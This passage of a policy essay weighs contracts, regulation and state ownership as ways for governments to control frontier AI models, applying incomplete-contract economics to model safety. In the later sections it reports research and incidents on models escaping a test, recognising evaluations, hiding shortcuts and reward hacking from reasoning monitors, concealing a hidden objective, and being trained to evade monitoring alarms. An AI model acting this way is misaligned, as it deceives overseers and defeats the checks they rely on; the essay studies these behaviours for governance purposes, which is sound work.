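A law can also be out of date soon after it passes. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that laws written in 2023 and 2024 ran a high risk of being ineffective because it was unclear then what form AI's risks would take. A bill circulating in October, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attributed to Anthropic, would treat as frontier any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks asked whether that was still the frontier and warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Statutes also have gaps. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure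 of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI told the European regulator. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* questions whether the act clearly required it to.

This objection is strongest against rules that describe the technology. Rules that describe the government's conduct last longer. If Congress required a warrant before an agency could assemble purchased data into a profile of an American, the requirement would apply in the same way whichever AI model the agency used, and even if clerks did the work.

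Sacks's other charge is "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argues that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of audits and risk assessments, while companies making small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly those that users can download and alter. The charge has some force against Amodei's outline, since Anthropic would help to write rules that its smaller rivals must also meet. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supports regulation but is also wary of accepting it from Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But Sacks's argument hardly applies to a law on what the Pentagon may do, because such a law would place most of the burden on the Pentagon and stop developers from winning business by accepting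 looser terms.

### How a formal relational contract works

A contract can also allow for events that nobody predicted. *A New Approach to Contracts*, a 2019 Harvard Business Review article by the lawyer David Frydlinger, Oliver Hart and Kate Vitasek of the University of Tennessee, describes how. It starts from a problem that Hart had studied with the economist John Moore. People use a contract to judge what the other side owes them. When events leave one side feeling cheated, it cuts back in small ways that no court can punish, perhaps by answering slowly or by moving its best engineers to another customer. Hart and Moore call this shading. Longer contracts do little to prevent it, because the grievance usually comes from something the parties did not foresee.

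A formal relational contract is a signed, legally enforceable contract that also sets out how the parties will treat each other. The pensions department and its developer would begin by agreeing on shared objectives. Where the ordinary contract specified a number of hours of service, these objectives might be that caseworkers reach the right decision the first time and that no claimant loses a pension because a summary left out evidence.

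The parties next adopt guiding principles for cases the contract does not mention. The 2019 article proposes six: reciprocity, autonomy, honesty, loyalty, equity and integrity. Autonomy means that neither side uses its power to force a decision on the other, so the developer could not exploit the department's dependence by demanding a ruinous price for keeping the old version. Equity means sharing unexpected costs and gains fairly, so the department would not pay for all the retesting.

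The parties then set up joint bodies. Caseworkers and engineers might meet every two weeks to review bad summaries and refer problems they could not resolve to a board of senior staff from both sides. The contract also sets a procedure for changes. Before replacing a model, the developer might run the new version on 500 old letters chosen by the department, and the board would decide whether to switch, wait or run both for a time. The exit procedure specifies how long the service continues after notice and who hands over which records.

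This arrangement leaves the developer in control of its model, but requires it to explain a change before making it and gives the department a place to object. Most of the principles remain non-contractible, because a judge can easily tell whether a meeting took place but not whether anyone was loyal. They work mainly because both parties want the arrangement to continue.

### The evidence from existing partnerships

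Frydlinger, Hart and Vitasek's best-known example is commercial. After Dell and FedEx fell out over a detailed contract for handling returned computers, they replaced it with a relational one, and within two years had cut costs by 42% and scrap by 67%. These are large reductions, but they come from one pair of companies and were reported by people who promote the method. Scrap is also far easier for a company to count than unfair decisions are for a ministry.

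Evidence from government is thinner. Somers, in *From rigid legalese to relationships*, describes the two cases in *Contracting for Public Value*, a 2026 book by Carolyn Heinrich of Vanderbilt University and four co-authors. Indiana hired IBM to automate its welfare services under a contract with rigid performance measures and no way to adapt them. When the work went badly, each side used the contract to punish the other, and they spent about a decade in court. In Kirklees, in northern England, three organisations worked together to keep people at risk of homelessness in their homes. They met regularly to review the data, saw early that some measures needed changing, and changed them. The same habits helped them adapt when Covid-19 disrupted the service.

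Heinrich attributes the difference to the relationships that the Kirklees partners deliberately built alongside the contract. That may be right, but two cases are not enough to show it. Automating a state's welfare system is a different job from helping tenants, and an organisation set up to prevent homelessness has less reason than IBM to fight over money. Indiana is the closer parallel to buying AI, but it is better evidence of how a rigid contract fails than of whether a relational one would have succeeded. Heinrich and her co-authors don't claim that one form suits everything, and they would give a ten-year research partnership a different mix of formal and relational terms from a two-year technical contract.

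Van Lier applies the idea directly to AI in *Government AI adoption*. He works at Oxford's Government Outcomes Lab, as do two of Heinrich's co-authors, so the two proposals are not independent. Van Lier argues that highly specified contracts give officials an "illusion of accountability" when nobody yet knows how a system will behave. He would have the parties revise the contract as they learn, and his group is testing tools for this with the consultancy Public Digital. He admits that fairness would remain hard to specify or verify, and that suppliers would still know more than buyers. He reports no results from an AI contract, and his case for using such contracts for AI rests on analogy with other services.

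### Trust, turnover and favouritism

A relational contract depends on people who remember what they agreed. American military officers commonly change posts every two or three years, and a new administration replaces the political leadership. An official who inherits a joint board may see it only as giving a supplier an unusual say in the department's decisions. Hegseth's department kept Anthropic's limits for months and then made them unacceptable with one memo.

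The parties also need to expect more business from each other. A company that hopes for renewal has a reason to behave well, but public bodies have to reopen most contracts to competition, and promising renewal would defeat the purpose of that competition. European law also limits substantial changes to a contract, so a board that keeps adapting one may change it so much that the law requires the ministry to put it out to tender again.

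The close contact that makes a joint board useful can also lead to favouritism. A developer that spends three years on the board learns what the ministry will want next and gets to know the officials who will write the specification, advantages its rivals lack. The Pentagon's agreements already let four developers comment on its AI strategy, and a developer outside that group would have reason to complain. It would help to publish the board's decisions and to let officials from outside the programme choose the next supplier. But both measures would make the relationship more formal again, and many decisions could not be published because they concern classified work.

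### What would have helped in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic and the department already had some elements of a relational contract in their two-year agreement and in the respectful correspondence between Amodei and Michael. They had no regular place to raise concerns, so the Anthropic employee's question about the Maduro operation reached the Pentagon through Palantir. A joint body with security-cleared members could have taken the question directly. Creating one is probably the easiest of the proposed improvements.

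A procedure for change might also have dealt with the telephone call that Michael described. The parties could have agreed that a commander decides an urgent borderline case and that the joint body reviews the decision within a week. But Anthropic would have had to give up its veto in such cases, and a later review could not undo a death caused by an autonomous weapon.

An agreed exit would have helped less than it seems. Amodei offered an orderly handover, and the department designated the company a supply chain risk anyway. The principle of autonomy plainly rules out such pressure, but the department acted under a statute. American courts are reluctant to read a contract as surrendering the government's statutory powers, so only Congress could have reliably removed the threat.

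Congress could also have prevented the dispute over surveillance by requiring specific approval before the department used AI to analyse Americans' data in bulk. Anthropic's limit would then have been largely redundant, and the department would have had little reason to fight it. The limit on autonomous weapons is better suited to a relational contract, because Anthropic justified it by saying the models were not yet reliable enough. The two sides could have agreed on tests and a date to reconsider the ban, starting from the joint work on reliability that Amodei had offered.

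## The view that the state should own or part-own AI developers

Even the best relational contract leaves the developer owning the model, so the developer decides if a joint board cannot agree. Supporters of public ownership argue that if the questions a contract leaves open are the ones that matter most, the state can be sure of settling them only by owning the model and so holding the residual control rights. A department that owned its model could have kept the old version for disability claims without anyone's consent.

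In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute extends the Pentagon's argument from accountability. He finds it defensible for now that developers make the models and officials decide how to use them. But he doubts that governments can remain just customers and occasional regulators once AI is used throughout civil life, especially if a developer's models help to build their successors and turn a small lead into a permanent one. He also quotes Altman, who wrote during the Pentagon dispute that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most work, might be better built as a government project, though Altman himself concluded only in favour of closer partnership.

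The argument from incomplete contracts has a gap, though, because a government can give a company orders as well as buy from it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes how US officials in 2026 temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because of a reported way to bypass its safeguards. The government owned no part of the company. Ownership adds most when the state wants a developer to do something, because a regulator can hold back a release but would struggle to make a company assign its best researchers to work on disability letters.

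### What each form of ownership controls

Under full nationalisation, the state buys or seizes the company and decides which models it trains, who may use them and when to retire them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, thinks this very unlikely in the United States because paying the market price would cost trillions of dollars, seizure without payment would meet fierce legal and political resistance, and the government has hardly run a large nationalised industry in decades. The Cairo Review expects Washington to become more involved with developers in stages, first through testing, then a say over some releases, then classified development and priority access to computing. It sees outright seizure as an option for a crisis.

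The United States has used another model since the Second World War, in which the government owns a laboratory and a contractor runs it. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. At Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, the government owns the site, the equipment and the weapons designs. The contractor, a company set up by two universities and the research institute Battelle, employs the scientists and manages the work. The government agrees the programme, reimburses the costs and pays a fee that depends on performance. It can also replace the contractor while most of the staff stay. In 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in an underground store, and the government withheld most of that year's fee. The laboratory kept operating when a new contractor took over in 2018.

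In an AI laboratory run this way, the state would own the data centre, the training code and the model, and a developer would supply the staff under a multi-year contract. The state could then change developers without losing the model. But a frontier model can lose its lead in months, whereas the weapons laboratories' main products change slowly. Last year's model would be worth little if the people able to train the next one had left.

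A special share, or "golden share", gives the state a veto over particular decisions. The US government took one in US Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel, and can use it to block major corporate decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer might cover a foreign takeover, publication of the model's parameters or the retirement of a version that public services rely on. That last veto would have saved the pensions department's old model. But the decisions it covers have to be listed in advance, so a golden share has the same weakness as a contract, and the state cannot use a veto to make a developer build anything.

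A minority stake normally gives the state votes in proportion to its shares, but the government can agree to give up control of those votes. In August 2025 the US government acquired 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. According to SoftwareSeni, a software company's blog, the shares carry no board seat or veto, and the government votes them as management recommends. Intel also granted the government a warrant to buy more shares at a fixed price, but only if the company gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. The warrant makes such a sale more expensive for the other shareholders but does not prevent it.

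| Form | What the state can decide | What it cannot decide |
|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | Everything, within the law | Whether the staff stay |
| Government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory | The programme, the choice of operator and the fate of the model | Daily management and most hiring |
| Special share | Whether the listed decisions go ahead | Anything off the list |
| Minority stake on Intel's terms | Almost nothing | Almost everything |
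| Joint project with allies | Whatever the partners' agreement gives each government | Whatever it gives to the others |

### What governments held by December 2026

The US government had stakes in 41 companies at the start of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In July, when there were 30 deals worth about $26.7 billion, Fortune (2026) found no consolidated public record of them. The Intel stake was by then worth $42 billion. The government had also bought stakes in xLight, which is developing lasers for chipmaking, and nine quantum computing companies. Taiwan's government has held shares in TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, since the company was founded, and has a seat on its board.

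None of the American holdings was in a frontier developer. In June Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, though Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI had offered a 5% stake, but there was no deal by early December. Trump was also considering a stake in Nvidia, but had not raised it with the company or named a size or price, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026). Foreign states already own small parts of the leading developers through their investment funds. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority in Anthropic, all as financial investors.

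The Intel deal is the best evidence of how such stakes come about. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes Intel board papers that a shareholder lawsuit revealed. They record a Commerce Department lawyer telling Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", and advice that "rejection will have consequences". The department's account may differ, since the papers are Intel's own and the full meeting notes remain sealed at its request. If the papers are accurate, this was hold-up, because Intel was counting on grants that Congress had intended to come without any claim on its shares, and the government used that dependence to change the terms. The government's power over Intel came from the grants and existed before it owned any shares.

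### A joint project for frontier training

Belfield's alternative is a partnership between the US government, allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. He starts from cost, estimating in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars, an investment few companies could risk. Allies would share the cost and contribute what the United States lacks, including the Dutch and Taiwanese parts of the chip supply chain. His model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin developed for the United States and its allies, though he acknowledges its notorious delays and cost overruns.

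The partners would begin by promising to buy the next generation of AI chips. They would build one computing cluster, probably in the United States, train a model on it as a pilot, and pay for a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Licensed companies and public agencies in each country could then adapt the model and sell access to it. If the project succeeded, chipmakers would offer their most advanced chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a time. Older chips would go to the licensed companies and agencies. Belfield stresses that no law would ban private frontier training. But a developer outside the partnership would lack the chips and would have to train smaller models or build on the partnership's, which would be close to a ban for a company whose business depends on having the best model.

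Belfield compares private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He ranks the allied project first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, second to a national project for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and he says he does not expect to settle the debate. He concedes that the plan would concentrate frontier training "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one", leave less room for experiment, and need strong oversight by Congress and the courts. But he argues that rising costs are already concentrating the industry.

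His ranking on misuse is the hardest to accept. It relies on allies to restrain Washington, yet he expects the US government to make the decisions and only notify or consult the allies. Their main protection would be the ability to withdraw. If the chipmakers sold only to the partnership, an ally that withdrew would lose the best chips as well as the model, so the rule that draws developers in would also make it hard for allies to leave. The Netherlands and Taiwan could threaten to withhold their part of the supply chain, but Canada and Australia would have much less to bargain with.

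### A stake without control

S. Yash Kalash of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, wants the state to own shares in AI developers without running them. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that developers already benefit from public contracts, computing, energy and research grants, so the public should share in the gains. A ring-fenced fund, separate from any ministry that buys or regulates AI, would hold the stake. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended, and any directors it appointed would be independent, with a narrow financial mandate. Safety and liability rules would come from general laws enforced by independent regulators. Developers would still compete for government contracts, and the state would not promise to rescue them.

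Norway's state fund, which an independent manager runs, is the usual model for state ownership. It holds about $1.8 trillion across 9,000 companies, according to SoftwareSeni. But it invests only abroad and spreads its money so widely that no Norwegian minister has much reason to protect any one company. An American fund with 5% stakes in a few domestic developers would face far more pressure to protect them.

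Kalash's plan also gives up the control that ownership was meant to provide. A shareholder without votes could not have stopped the pensions department's model from changing. He does propose that developers who receive public support guarantee continuity for critical services and deposit essential model infrastructure with a third party. Both measures would have helped the department, but a government can negotiate them in a contract without owning a stake. The stake would bring in money and perhaps some public goodwill.

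### Innovation and staff

Private developers spend heavily because they expect to keep much of the gain, and state ownership would weaken that incentive. The standard economic model of public and private ownership addresses how large this loss would be and whether the added control would justify it. China offers some evidence for the concern about incentives. The Chinese government could take over a laboratory far more easily than the US government could, but according to the Cairo Review, it prefers to steer companies through computing, procurement and standards because it fears losing researchers and slowing development.

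Publicly owned developers can still compete with each other. In 1952 the US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, partly to give Los Alamos a rival. Belfield's single project would lack that competition. He would accept some loss of speed, since he thinks a clear lead over rivals would leave more time for safety.

Belfield expects state-level security to hurt recruitment and slow research, because employees might need citizenship, intrusive vetting and approval for foreign travel, and might work in windowless rooms without their phones. But he also thinks private developers will need similar protection against foreign spies, so much of this loss would occur whoever owned the laboratory. Pay is a problem specific to state ownership. A contractor running a state laboratory can offer more than a civil service salary, but it can't offer shares in a fast-growing company,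 which make up much of what AI developers pay.

### The state as owner, customer and regulator

A government that owns part of a developer may hesitate to investigate it, sue it or buy from its rivals. Kalash warns that companies could use a public stake to gain "political indulgence", and Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be looking for insurance against regulation and Chinese competition. The Intel papers support this concern, as they record advice that the board should consider the benefits of having "a friend in this administration", including help with customers. The Commerce Department, whose lawyer took part in the Intel talks, controls chip exports and houses the US institute that evaluates AI models. If it also acquired shares in OpenAI, it would be testing the models of a company it partly owned.

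One reply is that the federal government already taxes companies' profits at 21%, so a 5% stake adds less to its financial interest in their success than it might seem. But a stake ties officials to particular companies, and they can watch its value every day. Primack notes that Trump regularly boasts of Intel's gains since the deal. Under Altman's version, which Moon describes as a transfer of shares to US sovereign funds, at least no regulator would hold the shares.

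A ring-fenced fund would help more, but only if later governments respected it. Mueller (2026) reports in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. Congress could make interference harder by writing the limits on voting into the fund's founding statute. The limits on the Intel shares are only terms of a deal, which the government and Intel can renegotiate.

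### A model that only the executive controls

Full ownership would also remove a developer's ability to refuse the government. Anthropic could decline to supply Claude for mass surveillance, and OpenAI could run classifiers to block it, because both were separate from the government. In a state laboratory, the officials who wanted the surveillance would also control the model. Belfield, who favours a large state role, cites the Manhattan Project as a warning. Its managers drew on an account that they hid from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, and the public never debated whether to use the bomb.

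Wroe's reply would be that voters can remove a government but not a company's board. That is a good answer to private power in general but a poor one to secret abuse, because voters cannot punish abuse they never learn about. A state-owned laboratory can have some internal independence. Each year the directors of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories must give their own assessments of the stockpile, which officials must by law pass unaltered to the president, who must send them to Congress. Congress could give the head of a state AI laboratory a similar duty to report on how agencies use its models. But the weapons directors report on whether the weapons work and have no say over their use. An AI laboratory would need a check on use. The Institute for Law & AI, for example, proposes that Congress approve each sensitive deployment in advance. Such a check would matter more under state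 ownership than it does now, because no outside supplier would be left to refuse the government.

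## Whether safety can be written into a contract, and what follows for ownership

State ownership would give the government control over how a model changes, but it would also weaken the incentive to improve it. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, worked out when the control is worth the weaker incentive. Their main example was prisons, but the argument is about quality that cannot be written into a contract, and most of what a government means by a safe model is quality of this kind.

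### Two kinds of effort

In the theory, a government needs one service from one facility, which a single manager runs. The contract describes a basic service and fixes its price. The manager can then put effort into two things the contract does not cover. Effort e cuts costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i improves quality, for a gain of β(i), net of costs other than the effort itself. The theory measures everything in money, including effort, so the total gain is c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

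For the pensions department, a cost cut might mean compressing the model so that it needs less computation but misses more medical details. An improvement might mean spending a month teaching the model to flag letters it cannot read properly. Neither breaks the contract. Each extra unit of effort brings less than the one before, so the outcome depends on where the manager stops. In the table, c′ is the saving from one more unit of cost-cutting effort, b′ is the damage that unit does to quality, and β′ is the gain from one more unit of effort on quality.

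| | Cost cutting stops when | Quality improvement stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| The manager owns the facility | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| The government owns the facility | (λ/2)(c′ − b′) = 1 | (λ/2)β′ = 1 |

Society does best if the manager puts effort into cutting costs until another dollar of effort saves only a dollar, net of the damage the cuts cause. The manager should likewise put effort into quality until another dollar of effort yields only a dollar of improvement.

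A private owner holds the residual control rights, so it can cut costs without the government's approval. It keeps the whole saving and ignores the damage to quality, b′, which the government bears, so it cuts too much. If the owner improves quality, it is paid more only under a new agreement, because the government has already agreed a price for the basic service. Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. An owner who gets half the benefit stops too soon, when another dollar of effort would still yield two dollars of improvement.

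A public manager is an employee and needs approval for either change. The government will subtract the damage before it shares any saving, so b′ matters again. But the manager is in a weak bargaining position, because once they have shown how to make a change, the government can hire a replacement to continue it and lose only a fraction, λ, of the gain. The two sides bargain over that fraction, and the manager gets half of it. λ measures how hard the manager is to replace, from 0 if the government would lose none of the gain to 1 if it would lose all of it. Public managers put too little effort into both cutting costs and improving quality, and only an irreplaceable one puts as much effort into quality as a private owner would.

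Costs are therefore always lower under private ownership. Quality can be higher or lower, because a private owner harms it more through cost cutting but also does more to improve it.

### A worked example

Suppose that cost-cutting effort e saves c = 4√e, quality effort i adds β = 4√i, every dollar saved does θ dollars of damage (so b = θc), and λ = 0.5. A private owner cuts costs until 2/√e = 1, so e = 4, which saves 8 and does 8θ of damage. The owner also chooses i = 1, which adds 4 in quality. After subtracting the five units of effort, the total gain is 7 − 8θ. A public manager chooses e = (1 − θ)²/4 and i = 1/4, for a total gain of 1.75(1 + (1 − θ)²).

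| Damage per dollar saved (θ) | Private owner | Public manager, λ = 0.5 | Public manager, λ = 1 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3.5 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.73 | 4.69 | 6.25 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.19 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1.86 | 3.19 | 4.25 |
| 1 | −1 | 1.75 | 3 | 4 |

Private ownership is much better when cuts do little harm, and public ownership is better once θ passes about 0.63. The private owner makes the same cuts in every row because the damage falls on somebody else. The public manager cuts less as the damage rises, but also misses many worthwhile cuts when the damage is small. These functions were invented for convenience, so the 0.63 threshold doesn't carry over to real contracts.

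The column for λ = 1 matters for AI because few people know how to train a frontier model. If nobody could replace the staff of a state laboratory, the crossover would fall to θ = 1/3, so scarce talent strengthens the case for public ownership. But this holds only if the state pays the staff their half of the gain. Staff on a government pay scale, or employed by a contractor that cannot offer shares, would get much less than half and would work as if λ were low.

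Hart and colleagues leave out cost cuts that do more harm than they save. An AI developer, for example, might skip two weeks of testing and release a model that helps someone attack a power grid. A government that saw such a cut coming would pay the developer not to make it. The developer could then profit by finding other harmful cuts and being paid not to make them, which is another form of hold-up.

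### Prisons, missiles and language models

In the theory, the answer depends on how much damage a contractor can do without breaking the contract. Prison contracts are detailed but still leave a lot of room for damage. In the 1990s the American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, 38 of them mandatory, but most only required a prison to have a written policy on a subject, without specifying what the policy should be. Private prisons were perhaps 10% cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. In one Tennessee comparison over 15 months, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, against 21 and 51 at two state prisons, though the prisons may have reported injuries differently. At a detention centre in New Jersey, the contractor could hire guards whose experience was in guarding warehouses. When detainees rioted in June 1995, the guards ran away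 and called the police from a pay phone. Hart and colleagues thought the case against privatising prisons was plausible, and strongest for maximum-security ones.

They reached the opposite conclusion about weapons. A contractor might do serious damage by cutting corners on a missile, but the buyer can require the missile to pass well-specified tests, and innovation in weapons is extremely valuable. Officials who compare a frontier model to a missile are arguing about who chooses the target, but the comparison also assumes that the buyer can test the product against a specification. GSA's clause, which includes "reasonable efforts" and a duty to report changes, looks more like the prison standards.

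Foreign policy is an extreme case because no contract could describe it in advance. If a private contractor carried it out, the government would have to renegotiate whenever its policy changed, and the contractor could charge heavily each time. An agency that keeps finding new uses for a model faces a mild version of this problem if it has to negotiate each one. An "any lawful use" clause avoids those negotiations, which is a better argument for it than most of those officials made in public.

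With police and armed forces, timing matters too. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss the general at once, but it would have to wait for a private army to break its contract, by which time it might be too late. The difference is smaller for American officials, who can end most contracts without a breach, "for convenience", but doing so doesn't give the government the AI model.

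### How much of a model's safety a contract can specify

A contract can easily set the hours of service, the model version, the location of the data and a minimum score on a test the buyer has written. It can be more precise about the ordinary software around a model, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program will never do certain things. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the software must never do. Nobody can yet state exactly what it means for a summary to omit nothing important to a disability claim, let alone for a model never to mislead its operator.

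Buyers therefore rely on tests, which show only how a model behaves while it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. The best models did far better than chance, though not as well as people. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, although the study does not show that any model does. A good score before purchase is therefore weaker evidence about the following year than the same score would be for a missile.

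An alternative is to monitor the model as it works, and much of this monitoring consists of reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested whether that reasoning is complete by adding hints about the answer to questions. Among the cases where a model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%, so someone reading the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence. Both are early reasoning models, and the figures for current ones may be quite different.

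A contract that paid for fewer shortcuts in a model's written reasoning could make matters worse, because training to meet that target can teach the model to hide them. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that took shortcuts on coding tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem. Penalising the model during training for reasoning that revealed a shortcut taught it to hide its intentions, and it still took shortcuts at a significant rate.

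Some flaws are hard to find without access to the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the automated systems that score models' answers. They asked four teams to look for anything wrong with it. Three teams could study the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model prompts, as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

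Hart and colleagues assume that both sides can see the quality even though no court can verify it. A government that buys a hosted service may not see it at all, because it has only the kind of access that the fourth team had. Ownership would give it the access that the other three teams had, though a contract could grant that too. Ownership helps a government stop a harmful change that it knows about. It helps much less with a change that nobody has noticed, except that an owner can order its staff to keep looking.

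How much a contract can cover also depends on how the AI is used. Each month, caseworkers at the pensions department could compare 300 letters with their summaries and count the medical details left out. A contract could limit that count, and a court could check it. Most of the damage from a bad update would then be contractible, so θ would be low and there would be a good case for buying from a private developer. Failures are harder to count when an agent writes software on a classified network for days at a time.

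### Training, hosting and monitoring by one company

A public-private partnership (PPP) is a long-term contract in which a private firm finances, builds or runs a public service and bears part of the risk. Governments often use PPPs to buy a building and its operation together. Hart (2003), in *Incomplete Contracts and Public Ownership*, asked when this bundling is wise. In his model, the builder can make two investments that the contract does not cover. A useful one, i, improves quality by β(i) and reduces running costs by γ(i). A harmful one, e, cuts running costs by c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), and the saving is too small to justify the effort and the damage. His example of a harmful investment is an electric fence that lets a prison employ fewer guards, although the government would have preferred guards.

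Society would do best with β′ + γ′ = 1 and e = 0. If the government pays one firm to build the prison and later hires another to run it, the builder gets a fixed price and makes neither investment. If the same firm does both, it bears the running costs, so it invests until γ′ = 1 and c′ = 1. It makes some of the useful investment, but too little because β goes to the government, and it also puts up the fence. Hart concluded that the government should hire one firm for both jobs when the service is easier to specify than the building, and two firms when the building is easier to specify. He thought schools and prisons probably called for two firms and hospitals perhaps for one, because measuring how a hospital treats patients may be easier than specifying the building.

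Training an AI model corresponds to building, and hosting it corresponds to operating. Nobody can specify a trained model in detail, but the pensions department can count missing details in summaries, so it makes sense for the developer to both train and host the model. A developer that will have to run the model at a fixed price and answer for its errors has a reason to train it with those costs in mind. Under OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, one company trains, hosts and monitors the model, whereas Anthropic trained its government model and handed it over. On Hart's reasoning, Anthropic's arrangement is better when the buyer can specify the product and OpenAI's when the buyer can specify the service, but classified work fits neither case very well.

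Monitoring differs from hosting because the developer can cut the cost of monitoring in a harmful way. A developer paid a fixed fee to monitor its own model saves money when there are fewer alarms to investigate. It can reduce alarms by making the model safer or by training the model not to set them off. Training the model not to set them off is the equivalent of Hart's fence, and the experiment by Baker and colleagues shows that a developer could do this while trying to make the model behave better. This is a good reason to separate monitoring from training, even where one company does the rest. However, an outside monitor would know less about the model and would depend on the developer for access.

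Private information gives another reason to combine building and operating. Bentz, Grout and Halonen (2005), in *What Should Governments Buy from the Private Sector*, consider an operator that knows its running costs when the government does not, and so can earn extra profit when they are low. If efficiency is cheap to achieve, a firm that expects to operate the asset will build an efficient one to earn that profit, and the government need not pay extra for it. If efficiency is expensive, separate contracts for building and operating are better. If governments choose on this basis, partnerships will mostly be used for projects that were going to be cheap anyway. A ministry's hosted AI services may therefore cost less than its in-house systems only because it outsourced the cheaper projects.

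### Ownership by the party that cares most

Under the usual theory of the firm, the party whose investment matters most should own the asset. In AI, that would be the developer. Besley and Ghatak, in *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, found that this changes if both parties benefit from the result regardless of who produces it. In their example, a government agency can spend 2 on improving a school, and it values the improvement at 1. A charity values the improvement at 5 but cannot make it.

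If the agency owns the school, it will finish the improvement once it has spent the money, even if the charity pays nothing, because the result is still worth 1 to it. The charity therefore pays nothing, and the agency, which would lose 1, never starts. If the charity owns the school, neither can finish the improvement without the other, so they have to agree, and they split the total value of 6 equally. The agency gets 3 for spending 2, so it makes the improvement. Ownership should go to the party that values the result most, even though the other party does all the work.

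Besley and Ghatak's rule is probably the best theoretical argument for public ownership of frontier models. If a safe model is worth more to the government than to the developer, the government should own it, no matter how much better the developer is at making models safe. Besley and Ghatak also found exceptions, and frontier AI resembles several of them. A profit-making firm that gets no other benefit from the project should still own it if the firm's investment is important enough. The investor should also own the asset if most of the gain is private, and developers sell most of what they produce. The rule can also fail when the two sides want different designs. Anthropic and the Pentagon both wanted a capable and reliable model but disagreed about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

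It is unclear which party cares more about safety. In his memo, Hegseth judged delay riskier than imperfect alignment, while Anthropic risked its agreement to keep two limits. Another administration might value safety far more than any developer does, but ownership is harder to change than a policy set by memo. The answer also depends on the kind of safety. The Pentagon cares more than most developers about a model failing in battle, but it showed less concern about a model assembling profiles of Americans.

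Shared ownership does better in some of these cases. Besley and Ghatak define it as an arrangement in which the project goes ahead only if both parties agree. It can be best when the party that cares less makes the more important investment. Schmitz (2001) also found, in *Partial Privatization and Incomplete Contracts*, that partial privatisation can be better than either full public or full private ownership. Neither result supports a stake like the one in Intel, which gives the government shares without a veto. A special share that covered retraining or the retirement of old versions would be closer to what the theory describes.

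### Where governments and AI markets differ from the theory

Hart and colleagues first assume that officials want what is best for society, then relax that assumption in two ways. A politician who takes bribes will privatise too much, because the owner of a private prison can pay bribes out of expected profits, while a warden whom the government can replace before signing a contract has nothing to offer. A politician who depends on the votes of public employees will privatise too little.

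Neither case covers an official who wants the harmful use. In the theory, public ownership protects quality because the manager needs approval from someone who takes the damage into account. An official who wanted to monitor political opponents would see the damage as a benefit and approve the use. The theory also has no seller who refuses a profitable request on principle, as Anthropic did, so its calculation of surplus leaves out what is lost when state ownership makes such a refusal impossible.

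The theory also leaves out competition. When customers can judge quality and choose among many suppliers, private firms lose business if they cut quality, so no public owner is needed. Hart and colleagues thought this worked well for schools, where parents choose, and less well for hospitals, where patients often can't tell what the staff failed to do. AI has features of both. The Pentagon has several suppliers on one portal, so a model that writes badly will soon lose users to another. But users will rarely notice that a model has become easier to trick, and competition may push developers to spend less on preventing this.

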